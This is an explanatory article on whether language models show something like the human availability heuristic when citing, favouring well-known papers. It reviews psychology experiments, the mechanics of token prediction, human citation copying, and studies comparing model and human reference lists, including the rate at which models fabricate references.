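# The availability heuristic in language models: why they may favour well-known sources when they cite

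## What is the availability heuristic, and how does a language model write a citation?

The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, often without counting. Someone who can quickly think of several divorced acquaintances, for example, will guess that the local divorce rate is high. Psychologists have studied this shortcut since the early 1970s, along with the errors it causes when things come to mind easily for reasons other than being common.

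Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting it piece by piece. When people ask them for references to scholarly work, they tend to name famous works. This looks like the availability heuristic, since the works repeated most often come up first. Whether the similarity is more than superficial depends on what psychologists mean by the term and on what happens inside a model when it writes a reference.

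### Judging by what comes to mind

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who introduced the availability heuristic, wrote in *Availability* (1973) that a person who uses it judges how common or probable something is from "the ease with which instances or associations" come to mind. Their argument starts from an old law of memory, that repetition strengthens associations. A person using the heuristic reasons in the other direction, inferring from the strength of an association how often it was repeated. This usually works because frequent things are easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an item easy to recall.

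People can use the availability heuristic by sensing how easy recall would be, without actually recalling anything. In one of the paper's ten studies, participants had seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. Across sixteen categories, the estimates correlated 0.93 with the numbers people listed when given two minutes.

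In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. In words of three or more letters, all five appear more often in third place. Yet 105 of the 152 people favoured first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate for each letter was that it appears first twice as often as third. The proposed reason is that words beginning with K, for example, are easier to think of than words with K later on.

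This result is weaker evidence for the availability heuristic than most textbooks imply. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, took up Lopes and Oden's 1991 objection that the five letters were unrepresentative, because twelve of the twenty English consonants are more common in first place. Someone who knew only that most consonants follow this pattern would have made the same mistake without relying on ease of recall. Sedlmeier and colleagues then ran three studies in German with a wider range of letters, and judgements generally followed the true proportions. Later, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the original task at twenty universities and online. They found that 1,612 of 3,088 people favoured first place, or 52 per cent, compared with 69 per cent in 1973. Judgements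 of K and L showed the predicted bias, N showed the opposite, and R and V showed no difference. The bias has not vanished, however, and was clearer when participants estimated ratios.

A second experiment from the 1973 paper is more relevant to citation because it is about fame. Tversky and Kahneman recorded four lists of 39 names, read at one name every two seconds. Two lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other two reversed the sexes. The names ranged from very famous ones such as Richard Nixon and Elizabeth Taylor to less famous ones such as William Fulbright and Lana Turner. Some listeners then wrote down the names they could remember. On average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. A separate group of 99 people judged whether the list held more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. The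 famous names were outnumbered on every list, but they were distinguished by what listeners had heard about them before the experiment.

There are two possible explanations for this, and the difference matters a good deal for the comparison with machines. The listeners may have felt that the famous names came to mind easily and taken that feeling as evidence. Or they may have recalled a few names, most of them famous, and judged from that skewed sample, in which case the feeling of ease played no part in their judgment.

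In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) tested whether people judge by what they recall or by how easily they recall it. They asked forty students at a German university to describe six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved either assertively or unassertively. Pretests had shown that most people manage eight or nine examples without trouble and struggle beyond ten. The students then rated their own assertiveness on ten-point scales. If people judge by the content of what they recall, twelve examples of assertiveness should leave them feeling more assertive than six. But these students rated themselves at 6.3 after six examples and 5.2 after twelve. Among students who recalled unassertive behaviour, the ratings were 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after twelve. Students who struggled to find examples seem to have concluded that the trait could not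 be very typical of them.

The first experiment was small and its key result fell just short of conventional significance, but a second with 158 students repeated the pattern. In a third, students heard meditation music that supposedly helped or hindered the recall of certain memories. Those who could attribute the ease or difficulty of recall to the music stopped using it as evidence about themselves. They rated themselves as more assertive after recalling twelve examples of their assertive behaviour (4.8) than after recalling six (3.9), as one would expect if they judged only by what they recalled.

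Later evidence is mixed here too. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect, which publication bias may have inflated. The feeling of ease accounted for about a third to a half of that effect. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) failed to reproduce the original assertiveness finding with 661 people. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated twelve experiments on a large national sample, where only the assertiveness study failed to replicate. The size of the effect is therefore in doubt, but judging from what one has recalled is still a different process from judging by how the recall felt.

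### From training text to a reference

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. The units of text are tokens, which may be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Training begins with a huge collection of documents. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, and nudges the weights so that this token would receive a higher probability next time. In symbols, the algorithm works to reduce

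−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

averaged over the whole collection, where xₜ is the true token at position t. The penalty is large when the model gave the true token a low probability and close to zero when it gave it nearly all the probability.

When a training document cites Tversky and Kahneman, the adjustment to the model's weights makes that string of names, year and title slightly more probable after similar text. Thousands of such documents make the model strongly disposed to produce the string. In this sense, a model's knowledge of a paper lies in its weights. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with older search systems, which match keywords and return stored documents. A model working from its weights has no catalogue or stored documents to draw on.

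Much depends on exposure, meaning how often a work, name or phrase appeared in the model's training text. According to *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), training encodes frequent facts strongly and rare ones weakly, and the rare ones are harder to retrieve. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a lower bound on false answers about facts that follow no pattern, such as a person's birthday. An article's page numbers are presumably facts of this kind. The bound depends on the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If many things appear only once in a sample, many more probably do not appear at all. A model can only guess at those missing facts or decline to answer.

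Researchers can estimate a model's exposure to a fact when they have the training text. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counted the sentences in a training corpus that mention both halves of a fact, such as a person and a birthplace, and then trained models on that corpus. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through training and found that models kept learning and forgetting them to the end, and that frequency alone did not determine which facts they learned or forgot. One model was also more accurate when the text had named the people or things involved explicitly. If that carries over to papers, a model should learn more from a sentence that gives a paper's title than from one that mentions "their earlier study".

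A language model writes a reference using the same mechanism as in training, but without learning. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Suppose a user asks where the availability heuristic comes from, and the output so far reads "Tversky, A., & Kahneman, D. (197". In a model that handles digits singly, the next digit largely determines which paper is cited, because Tversky and Kahneman published together in 1971, 1973 and 1974. If the digit is 3, the likely title is "Availability", followed by *Cognitive Psychology* and volume 5, whereas after a 4 the rest of the citation will probably describe a different paper. The model settles on a paper as it writes the details, one token at a time, rather than choosing the paper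 first and then copying them out.

The probability of the whole reference is the product of the probabilities along the way:

P(reference | request) = p(x₁ | request) × p(x₂ | request, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | request, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The probability of generating a whole reference is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so moderate uncertainty at each token makes a correct reference very unlikely. In an invented example, a reference has thirty tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.95, random sampling produces the whole reference correctly about 21 per cent of the time. At 0.6 per token, it does so about once in four and a half million attempts. A work repeated often enough in the training text to make each token nearly certain is therefore far more likely to be reproduced correctly than one the model has only partly learned.

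Nothing in the cycle checks whether the reference exists, either. During training the model predicts from genuine text, but in use it predicts from its own output, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes how one wrong early token can cause errors in the tokens that follow. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that when the correct facts are rare in the training text, a false continuation may be more probable than the true one. The model can then fabricate a reference, giving a plausible author, year, title and journal in the correct format for a work that does not exist.

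### Unequal mentions

Scholars cite a few works constantly and most works hardly ever. For example, when Sedlmeier and colleagues reviewed the history of the letter experiment in 1998, they found the result in almost every cognitive psychology textbook, but only one published replication, a one-page paper by Peter White from 1991. If a model were trained on psychology textbooks, its training data would contain many references to the 1973 paper and might contain none to White's. The assertiveness study is also cited often. Weingarten and Hutchinson counted 1,224 citations on Google Scholar by July 2017.

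Researchers read little of the literature in their own fields. The sociologist Robert Merton collected figures from the 1960s showing that any one chemist read about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals. In psychology, about half of the research reports in core journals were each read by one per cent of psychologists or fewer, and the most widely read report reached about seven per cent. These figures are old, and they count readers, whereas a model's training depends on mentions, but they give an idea of how little of the literature any one person knows when writing a reference list.

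Inequality of this kind can reinforce itself. In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, Merton (1968) used the term "Matthew effect" for a pattern in which eminent scientists get disproportionate credit for their contributions, while little-known scientists get too little for comparable work. Applied to papers, the term means that well-cited work attracts more citations because it is already well cited. One Nobel laureate whom Merton quotes came close to describing availability when explaining how one reads a list of authors: "You usually notice the name that you're familiar with."

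Famous works already appear more often than others in a model's training text, so a model that only reproduced the proportions of that text would still name famous works most of the time. Showing that the model adds a bias of its own takes further evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on how the model got its candidate sources.

### Where the candidates come from

The model described so far cites from memory, using what it learned in training without search or a supplied list. Its exposure to a work in training then affects both whether it cites the work and whether it gets the details right. It may leave out an obscure paper simply because it cannot produce the reference.

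A model that chooses from a supplied list doesn't have to recall sources from memory. The prompt might contain twenty abstracts with their authors and journals, including papers that the training text never mentioned. A familiar name could still sway the choice, since the model processes the list with the same weights it uses to recall sources. Experimenters can test for this by hiding the names or swapping them between abstracts while keeping everything else the same.

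Many current systems search for sources and then choose among them. The model writes a query, a search engine returns ranked results, and the model selects from those results. A famous work may end up in the answer because the query already contained its author's name, because the search engine ranked it near the top, or because the model preferred it. The reference list looks the same in each case, so anyone who wants to attribute a citation to the model's preference has to check the query and the search results.

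*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models for human-style biases, which it defines as systematic and reproducible departures from the correct answer, on tasks where one can compute that answer. A request for references rarely has a single correct answer, so a claim that a model over-selects famous works needs a stated baseline, such as the reference lists that human authors wrote or a random draw from the same candidates. Even a clear departure from the baseline leaves the cause open. The model may cite a well-known work because repetition has made it easy to produce, or because it is the better source, since famous works are often famous for good reason and may be what the user needs. Researchers also disagree over whether availability, a concept built around human recall, applies to machines at all.

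## How far does the comparison with human availability hold?

People use the availability heuristic to judge how common something is. A language model writing a reference list has a different task: it names works from memory or picks them from a set. Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with famous names included both kinds of task, since some listeners recalled the names and others judged whether there were more men or women. Only the listeners who judged could show the availability heuristic, and a model citing from memory is in the position of those who recalled names.

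"Ease" also means something different in a model. A person needs time and effort to recall an obscure name, and can treat that effort as evidence about the work. A standard language model does about the same amount of computation per token whether a title is obscure or famous. The closest thing it has to ease is the probability it assigns to the words, which already determines what it is likely to write. The model can produce a title without a further step that uses this probability to judge the work.

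The claim that models have an availability bias could therefore be read in at least three distinct ways, as a claim about accessibility, substitution or cue use. Each reading leads to a prediction that an experiment could contradict.

### Three readings and their predictions

On the accessibility reading, models cite works that appear often in their training data because those works are easier to produce, without any judgement about the works themselves. If so, a model should be more likely to cite a paper from memory the more often the paper appeared in training, and this preference should mostly disappear when the prompt supplies the candidates. If models favoured famous papers just as strongly when choosing from a supplied list, accessibility could not be the whole explanation.

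The part about recall has good support. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references and found that the quality of recall followed an S-shaped curve,

quality ≈ σ(a + b log N + c log f),

where N is the number of weights in the model, f is how well the training text covered the reference's topic, σ is an S-shaped function, and a, b and c are constants. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60 per cent of the variance across 16 models from four families, and 74 to 94 per cent within single families. For individual facts, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that OLMo, an openly documented model, recalled it correctly. On Smith and colleagues' curve a larger model can make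 up for lower exposure, so the accessibility reading implies that larger models should cite further into the obscure literature. Neither result settles which work a model will cite when it could recall several of them correctly.

The substitution reading is named after attribute substitution, Kahneman and Shane Frederick's 2002 term for answering a hard question by answering an easier one. A model that does this when citing picks a familiar paper instead of working out which paper best supports the claim. If the reading is right, the model's choice will tend to follow the famous name when an experimenter swaps the names between abstracts, even if the name has no bearing on what the user needs. If the model keeps choosing the same abstracts, the reading is wrong for that model and task.

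Under the cue-use reading, models favour well-known works because fame is evidence of quality. Cue use and substitution both predict that choices will follow a famous name, so moving names between abstracts cannot distinguish them. But a model that uses fame as a cue should rely on it less when the prompt contains better evidence of quality, or when the user wants something fame does not track, such as the newest work. If the preference stays equally strong in all these conditions, that is evidence for substitution.

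More than one interpretation can be true of the same model. For example, accessibility might matter most when the model cites from memory, and substitution when it chooses from search results.

### When a preference for known sources is sensible

Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer gave the best-known defence of relying on familiarity in 2002, with what they called the recognition heuristic. If a person recognises one of two objects and not the other, the rule is to infer that the recognised object scores higher on whatever is in question, such as the population of a city. The rule's validity is the proportion of such pairs in which it gives the right answer,

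validity = correct / (correct + wrong),

and it beats guessing whenever this exceeds one half. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes it as a rule that stops at the first cue that distinguishes the options, and notes that it has done surprisingly well even in financial forecasting. Gigerenzer's explanation was that the names people meet on television, in conversation and in headlines carry information about the world.

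This is part of a wider dispute in psychology over heuristics. Tversky and Kahneman emphasised the errors that heuristics cause, whereas Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that heuristics are "ecologically rational", meaning that they work well in the environments they suit and fail outside them. As Huang and colleagues point out, both camps accept that people who use heuristics depart systematically from the normative answer in laboratory tasks. They disagree about what this implies about human reasoning.

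The recognition heuristic fits citation only loosely. It applies when a person recognises exactly one of two options, whereas a large model has probably had some exposure to many of the papers on a list, though more to some than to others. The question of which city has more people also has one right answer, while the right paper to cite depends on what the citation is for. If a user asks where the availability heuristic comes from, the 1973 paper is the correct answer, however famous it is. If the user asks whether the letter experiment holds up, *Many Labs 3* is a better answer, and citing only the 1973 paper is not enough.

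Fame can also be useful evidence at one moment and useless the next. In an invented example, 60 per cent of the famous papers on a topic suit the user's purpose, compared with 30 per cent of the obscure ones. A model that sees only two titles, one famous and one obscure, should choose the famous paper. Suppose it then reads both abstracts. The famous paper's abstract gives no indication either way, but the obscure paper's abstract is of a kind five times as common among suitable papers as among unsuitable ones. By Bayes's rule, the odds that the obscure paper is suitable become

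(0.3 / 0.7) × 5 ≈ 2.14,

or a probability of about 68 per cent, which puts it ahead. A model that still chose the famous paper would now be making an error. This is why a preference for known names is easier to defend when a model has nothing else to go on than when it has the abstracts in front of it.

A preference for well-known sources can be sensible for each user and still do harm when many people rely on it. If millions of people ask the same model about the same topics and get the same few papers, those papers gain citations that don't reflect any new assessment of their quality. Fame then becomes a less reliable sign of quality.

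### Copied references among people

Human authors may already have weakened the cue in this way, by copying references from other papers' lists. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, used misprints to estimate how common this copying is. If many authors give the same wrong page number for a paper, they probably took it from one another. Their example was a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless with about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained misprints, but only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and one appeared 78 times.

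Dividing 45 by 196 gives a first estimate that 23 per cent of citers consulted the original. This assumes that everyone who introduced a new misprint had read the paper, which is doubtful, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model without that assumption. Each new citer finds the paper in an existing reference list, consults the original with probability R, and otherwise copies the reference. Either way, the citer may introduce a new misprint. With N citations, T misprints and D different misprints, this leads to

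R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D),

which comes to about 0.22. In later work on twelve well-known physics papers, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, obtained values of R from 11 to 58 per cent with this formula and concluded that authors copy about 70 to 90 per cent of citations. The twelve papers are all famous, because only famous papers collect enough misprints to analyse. Under the same model, authors who cite less prominent papers are more likely to have read them: a paper with ten citations would have about four readers among its citers.

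The main objection is that copying a reference does not show that the author never read the work. *Sloppy Science*, a Princeton CITP blog post responding to press coverage of the first study, calls this inference a fallacy. Eugene Garfield, founder of the Science Citation Index, likewise argued that authors may use someone else's list to quickly find the details of a paper they once read. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that someone holding the original had little reason to copy the details from elsewhere, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. Their reply is plausible for people who had the paper in front of them, but it does not answer Garfield's case of a paper read years earlier.

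Other objections are about the counting, and Simkin and Roychowdhury checked several of them:

- Some repeated misprints came from papers with an author in common. Treating these as single errors raised the first estimate for the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper from 23 to 29 per cent.
- Some misprints are easier to make than others, so two authors could make the same one independently. But even a misprint that accounted for one error in fifty would have turned up about four times by chance among 196, far short of 78.
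- The citation database introduces errors of its own. Of 88 supposed misprints that they looked up in the citing articles, 16 were correct in the original.

Other estimates vary widely. According to the US Office of Research Integrity's newsletter (2003), a physicist who had studied citation statistics estimated that about 50 per cent of citers read the original. *Theory of citing* also reviews two older studies. In one, Broadus looked at 148 papers that cited both a renowned book and a work whose title the book had got wrong, and found that 23 per cent repeated the error. In the other, Hoerman and Nowicke found seven papers that reproduced a quotation from an earlier article, and six of them repeated all three of that article's distortions. Copying also happens outside physics. *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard*, a post on the Groningen blog Mindwise, describes an incorrect reference to a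 2012 paper on the crisis of confidence in the social sciences, which 21 other papers copied exactly. Copying is clearly common, but the estimate that only one citer in five reads the original is inferred from repeated misprints, which cannot confirm whether someone read the paper.

Copying could also make papers famous whatever their quality. Simkin and Roychowdhury imagined scientists who each pick a few papers at random, cite them, and copy some of their references. They compared this model with about 18,500 papers published in *Physical Review D* between 1975 and 1994, of which 44 had at least 500 citations. If citations had been distributed at random, the chance of any given paper reaching 500 would have been effectively zero. If each scientist picks five papers and has a 14 per cent chance of copying each reference in them, the chance is 1 in 420, which gives about 44 such papers. However,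 Simkin and Roychowdhury chose those two numbers to match the data, and other processes can produce the same distribution. Copying could therefore be enough to create very famous papers, but we can't tell from this result how much quality contributed to these 44.

Copying may therefore be a closer human parallel than availability to a model's preference for famous works. An author can copy a reference without judging how common or how good the work is. They cite the paper because they saw it in someone else's citations, which is close to the accessibility reading. The comparison is imperfect because the author copies from one list, whereas a model citing from memory draws on weights shaped by many lists. The two processes also reinforce each other. A copied reference adds as much to a paper's exposure in training text as one chosen after careful reading, so a model may learn a ranking of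 papers that partly reflects copying.

### Attempts to test models for availability

Several research groups have tested language models for an availability heuristic, with quite different manipulations under the same name.

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, studied Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer programs. They suspected that, when asked for an unusual program, it would write a similar but more common one. Programmers more often square numbers and then add them, as in calculating a distance, than add them and then square the sum. The experiment used twelve combinations of arithmetic operations, each in both orders. Codex was right 50 per cent of the time when the request followed the supposedly common order and 17 per cent when it followed the other. Where reversing the order led to an error, 75 per cent of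 the outputs were the program for the common order. In one case Codex correctly named its function "square_sum" but then squared the inputs before adding them.

This comes close to the accessibility reading, because the common program was not in the prompt and had to come from training. However, the test is small, and Jones and Steinhardt conjectured, without counting, that one order was more frequent on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The unusual order might also have been harder for Codex for another reason, such as the way English expresses it.

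Jones and Steinhardt's test of attribute substitution is more relevant to a model choosing from a list. They asked Codex to write a simple function, such as one that adds its inputs, but to give it a name that described a different calculation. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to below 5 per cent, and 52 to 80 per cent of the programs did what the name described, depending on where the name appeared. A model choosing sources might similarly favour a famous author's name over the content of an abstract. Yet they also noted that programs on GitHub may match their names more often than their written descriptions. If so, Codex was relying on a cue that had usually been right in training, and the result is consistent with both attribute substitution and the use of a reliable cue.

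In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) a choice between two phones. Phone B was cheaper and experts rated it slightly higher, but the boss's brother had bought one that broke within a week. ChatGPT chose Phone A in all 20 trials, as did 14 of 20 human participants. The study did not test a prompt without the story about the broken phone, so it does not measure how much the story changed the choice. It also concerns the weight a model gives to an anecdote, and neither ChatGPT nor the participants had to recall anything. Even so, a table in the 2024 review *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* lists the study as finding the availability heuristic in GPT-3.5.

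Suri and colleagues wrote new problems partly because the classic ones, and discussions of them, were probably in the training text. A model can give the expected answer to a famous experiment because it saw that answer in training, so the results of repeating the letter experiment directly would be hard to interpret.

A much larger evaluation does include a control. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases with 30,000 test cases set in management decisions. For availability, the model estimated the probability of an outcome from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. A second version of the question added a recent example of that outcome. The score is the difference between the two estimates divided by the larger one, so a rise from 70 to 80 per cent scores 0.125. GPT-4o averaged 0.13 for availability,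 compared with 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to shift towards a number mentioned beforehand.

Even a positive score is not necessarily an error, because a recent example of an outcome is evidence that it happens. Suppose someone's estimate of 50 per cent rests on ten past cases, five of which had the outcome. One more case with the outcome raises the estimate to six out of eleven, or about 55 per cent. This is ordinary learning from evidence, and it would score about 0.08 on a scale without the ten-point steps. Showing a bias would require knowing how much the example should have moved the estimate.

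Huang and colleagues include availability in their classification of biases, but list it among those that their benchmark, CogBias, does not test. They measured the family to which they assign availability by checking whether a model's choice between two options changed with the order of presentation, which it did in 30 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Availability appears only in the prompts for a separate experiment on the models' internal activity. In those prompts, they explained that vivid or recent events are easier to recall, then either encouraged the model to trust this or warned against it. A simple classifier used the model's internal activity to distinguish the two kinds of prompt with 98 per cent accuracy. This shows that the activity differs with the advice, but it is not evidence that anything was easier for the model to recall.

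### Does an example in the prompt measure availability?

The phone experiment and Malberg and colleagues' test both put the supposedly available item in the prompt. One can object that they measure only how strongly a model responds to its context, not what training made easy to recall. The model can read about the broken phone in the prompt, so it does not need to recall it from its weights. The experiment therefore would not show whether the model had seen many or few mentions of broken phones in training.

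Adding a recent example to a model's prompt resembles one way psychologists manipulate availability in people, which is to supply material shortly before the judgement. Tversky and Kahneman's listeners had only just heard the list of names, but they could no longer see or hear it when they judged it. They had to rely on memory, where the famous names had an advantage. A model with the example still in its prompt is more like a listener holding a printed copy of the list. The human experiment also measured recall directly. Malberg and colleagues cite research linking the speed of recall to estimates of probability, but their test has no equivalent measurement and uses the added example as a stand-in.

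One could check the objection by repeating the test with invented companies and events that the training text never mentioned. If the added example moved the estimates just as much, context would be enough to explain the effect, without exposure in training. A response to context matters when a model chooses from search results, but it cannot explain why a model citing from memory names famous works.

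A test closer to the human experiments would keep the prompt the same and vary exposure, using items that researchers had counted in the training text. The model would judge how common things are when exposure is misleading, as with causes of death that newspapers cover far out of proportion to how often they occur. Experiments on whether models judge popularity by exposure come closer to this design. Of the tests described here, only the one on Codex relied on something the model had to supply from training, and none asked a model for a reference.

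## Do models working from memory cite well-known papers more than people do?

Models working from memory usually cite better-known papers than people do. Several research groups have taken papers that people wrote, asked a language model to supply the references without searching, and compared citation counts. The models' references generally have far more citations than the original ones. But many of the references that models write from memory don't exist and so have no citation counts, and leaving them out makes the rest look more famous than the full set would. The answer also depends heavily on what the models' references are compared with.

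### Comparisons with human reference lists

*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 166 machine-learning papers from four major conferences. The researchers replaced the citations in each paper's introduction with numbers, gave GPT-4 the authors' names, the abstract and the introduction, and asked it to suggest a reference for each number. The papers first appeared online after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not copy their reference lists from that data. Over five runs it wrote 14,554 references, which the researchers looked up in Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers.

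About 64 per cent of GPT-4's references existed. Their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the human authors' references. Some of this gap might arise because GPT-4 named real works for only some of the numbered citations, but the medians still differed by 1,257 when Algaba and colleagues compared the real references only with the human references they replaced. The gap also remained among references of similar age, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar results, although their training data may have included the papers.

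The same group then extended the work well beyond machine learning. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025; published in *Quantitative Science Studies* in 2026), Algaba, Holst and colleagues used 10,000 papers from leading journals in 19 fields, dated 1999 to 2021. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked for as many relevant references as the paper itself contained, which came to 274,951 in total.

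Only 43 per cent of GPT-4o's references matched a record in the bibliographic database SciSciNet, and the rate stayed between 40 and 50 per cent whatever the year of the paper. The share of references that exist is probably a little higher, since a manual check found that five of 58 unmatched references were real. About 90 per cent of the matching references were among the most cited tenth of works from their field and year. Over 60 per cent were in the top 1 per cent, more than twice the share among the human references. This measure compares each work with others of the same field and age, so a tendency to cite older papers or heavily cited fields cannot explain the difference.

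GPT-4o also gave about 29 per cent of its real references for more than one of the 10,000 papers. That suggests concentration, but human authors also cite the same works as one another, so we would need the same figure for people to tell whether the model concentrates citations more than they do.

Newer models show the gap too, though not for every kind of citation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, tested six models on 1,746 papers from the 2025 natural language processing conferences. They removed each sentence that contained a citation and asked the model to write a replacement with the same number of references, given the sentences on either side, the section heading and the paper's title, venue and year. Another model then classified each citation as supporting the paper's argument, contrasting with it or merely mentioning earlier work. On a sample of 90 human-written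 sentences, its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 73 per cent of the time.

For citations of the same type, the models' references had been cited 1.3 to 4.5 times as often as the human ones. The ratio was 3.6 for GPT-5.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap was widest for supporting citations and much smaller for contrasting ones, where the ratio fell below 1 for two models (0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.78 for Claude 3.5 Haiku). The purpose of the citation evidently matters too, since a fixed preference for famous papers would not produce this pattern.

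### Which baseline?

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence, and checked 69,557 of them. The median citation count of the real references ranged from 359 to 1,132, depending on the model. The median paper in these fields has 50 to 100 citations, and Naser concluded that the models favour highly cited works.

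To find out whether models favour well-known papers more than people do, the papers models cite should be compared with the papers people cite, not with the median paper. People's citations also go mostly to highly cited papers, which is how those papers became highly cited. In a field of ten papers, where nine have 10 citations each and one has 910, the median paper has 10 citations, but 91 per cent of all citations go to the paper with 910.

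A model that named these ten papers exactly as often as people cite them would also name the big one 91 per cent of the time. Its median reference would have 910 citations, or 91 times as many as the median paper, without the model adding any preference of its own. More generally, if a field's papers have an average of μ citations with variance σ², the average citation count of the paper at the end of a random citation is

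Σc² / Σc = μ + σ² / μ,

where c is the citation count of each paper. In the example this comes to 829. The more unequal the field, the larger σ² is and the further the typical *cited* paper moves from the typical paper.

Human authors would also fail Naser's test. In Liu and colleagues' sample, the works people cited averaged between 322 and 670 citations, depending on why they were cited. These averages come from a single discipline and are not directly comparable with Naser's medians, but they are far above 50 to 100.

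Naser's prompts asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, so a model that responds with highly cited papers is doing as the user asked. This is another reason the audit can't show whether models choose famous works more often than human authors do, though it is good evidence about which models fabricate references.

A baseline can also bias the comparison in the other direction. In *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers*, Tian, Liu and Bu (2024) asked ChatGPT, Claude and GLM, a model from Tsinghua University, to recommend 50 papers in each of four areas of artificial intelligence. They compared the recommendations with 50 classics in the field, which they picked by sorting papers by citation count and then screening them by hand. The recommended papers had fewer citations on average, so Tian and colleagues concluded that the models have no extra preference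 for highly cited work.

A list of the most cited papers in a field will have more citations than almost any other list, even one whose author strongly favours famous papers. Tian and colleagues also raised the models' average by treating any recommendation with fewer than 100 citations as an error. The result shows that the models did not simply list the most cited papers, but they may still have strongly preferred famous ones.

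Human reference lists are a better baseline, since they show what people chose when writing the paper itself, but the people and the models did slightly different tasks. The authors knew their whole paper, had months to read, and could search databases and ask colleagues, while GPT-4o had only an abstract. An expert who had to suggest thirty references for a stranger's abstract, without looking anything up, might also name mostly famous works. None of these studies tested this. They compare what a model produces from memory with what people produce after research, so they cannot show that a model's memory favours famous papers more than a person's memory does.

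### The references that drop out

Most studies leave out fabricated references because these have no citation counts. Models reproduce famous papers more reliably than obscure ones, so leaving out the fabrications skews the remaining sample toward famous papers.

Suppose a model tries to cite 50 famous papers and 50 obscure ones, and gets 90 per cent of the famous references and 20 per cent of the obscure ones right. A researcher can then verify 45 famous references and 10 obscure ones. Famous papers make up 82 per cent of this verified sample (45 of 55), although the model tried to cite both kinds equally. This is survivorship bias, because the sample leaves out the references that the model got wrong.

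*ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024) assigned zero citations to fabricated articles and to cases where GPT said it could not provide one, but counting failures as zeros also distorts the average. Suppose that each famous paper in the example has 1,000 citations and each obscure one has 10. The 100 papers that the model set out to cite then average 505 citations. Leaving out the failures raises the average to 820, which exaggerates the model's preference for famous papers, while counting them as zeros lowers it to 451, which understates that preference.

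There is direct evidence that the dropouts are not random. Algaba and colleagues found that where GPT-4 fabricated a reference, the human authors had cited relatively little-known works. Where GPT-4 named a real work, the human references had more citations, and they had the most where the paper itself cited the work GPT-4 named. So the real references come disproportionately from the parts of a paper where even people cite well-known work.

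An experiment by Algaba and colleagues helps show how much of the gap this explains. They told GPT-4 which of its references did not exist and asked it to replace them with real ones. The share of real references rose from about 65 to 86 per cent, and the new references had almost the same distribution of citation counts as the earlier ones. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that has failed to reproduce an obscure paper may switch to a famous one when the user insists on a reference that exists. The replacement would then not show which paper the model would originally have cited.

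Excluding fabricated references is a less likely explanation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result, because about 90 per cent of its references were real. In the worst case, every fabricated reference stood for a work with fewer citations than any of the real ones. Adding those works back would move the median only from the 50th to about the 44th percentile of the real references. Unless citation counts fall very steeply between those two points, the exclusions can account for little of Claude's gap. Claude may have seen the papers in training, but memorising their reference lists would have narrowed the gap.

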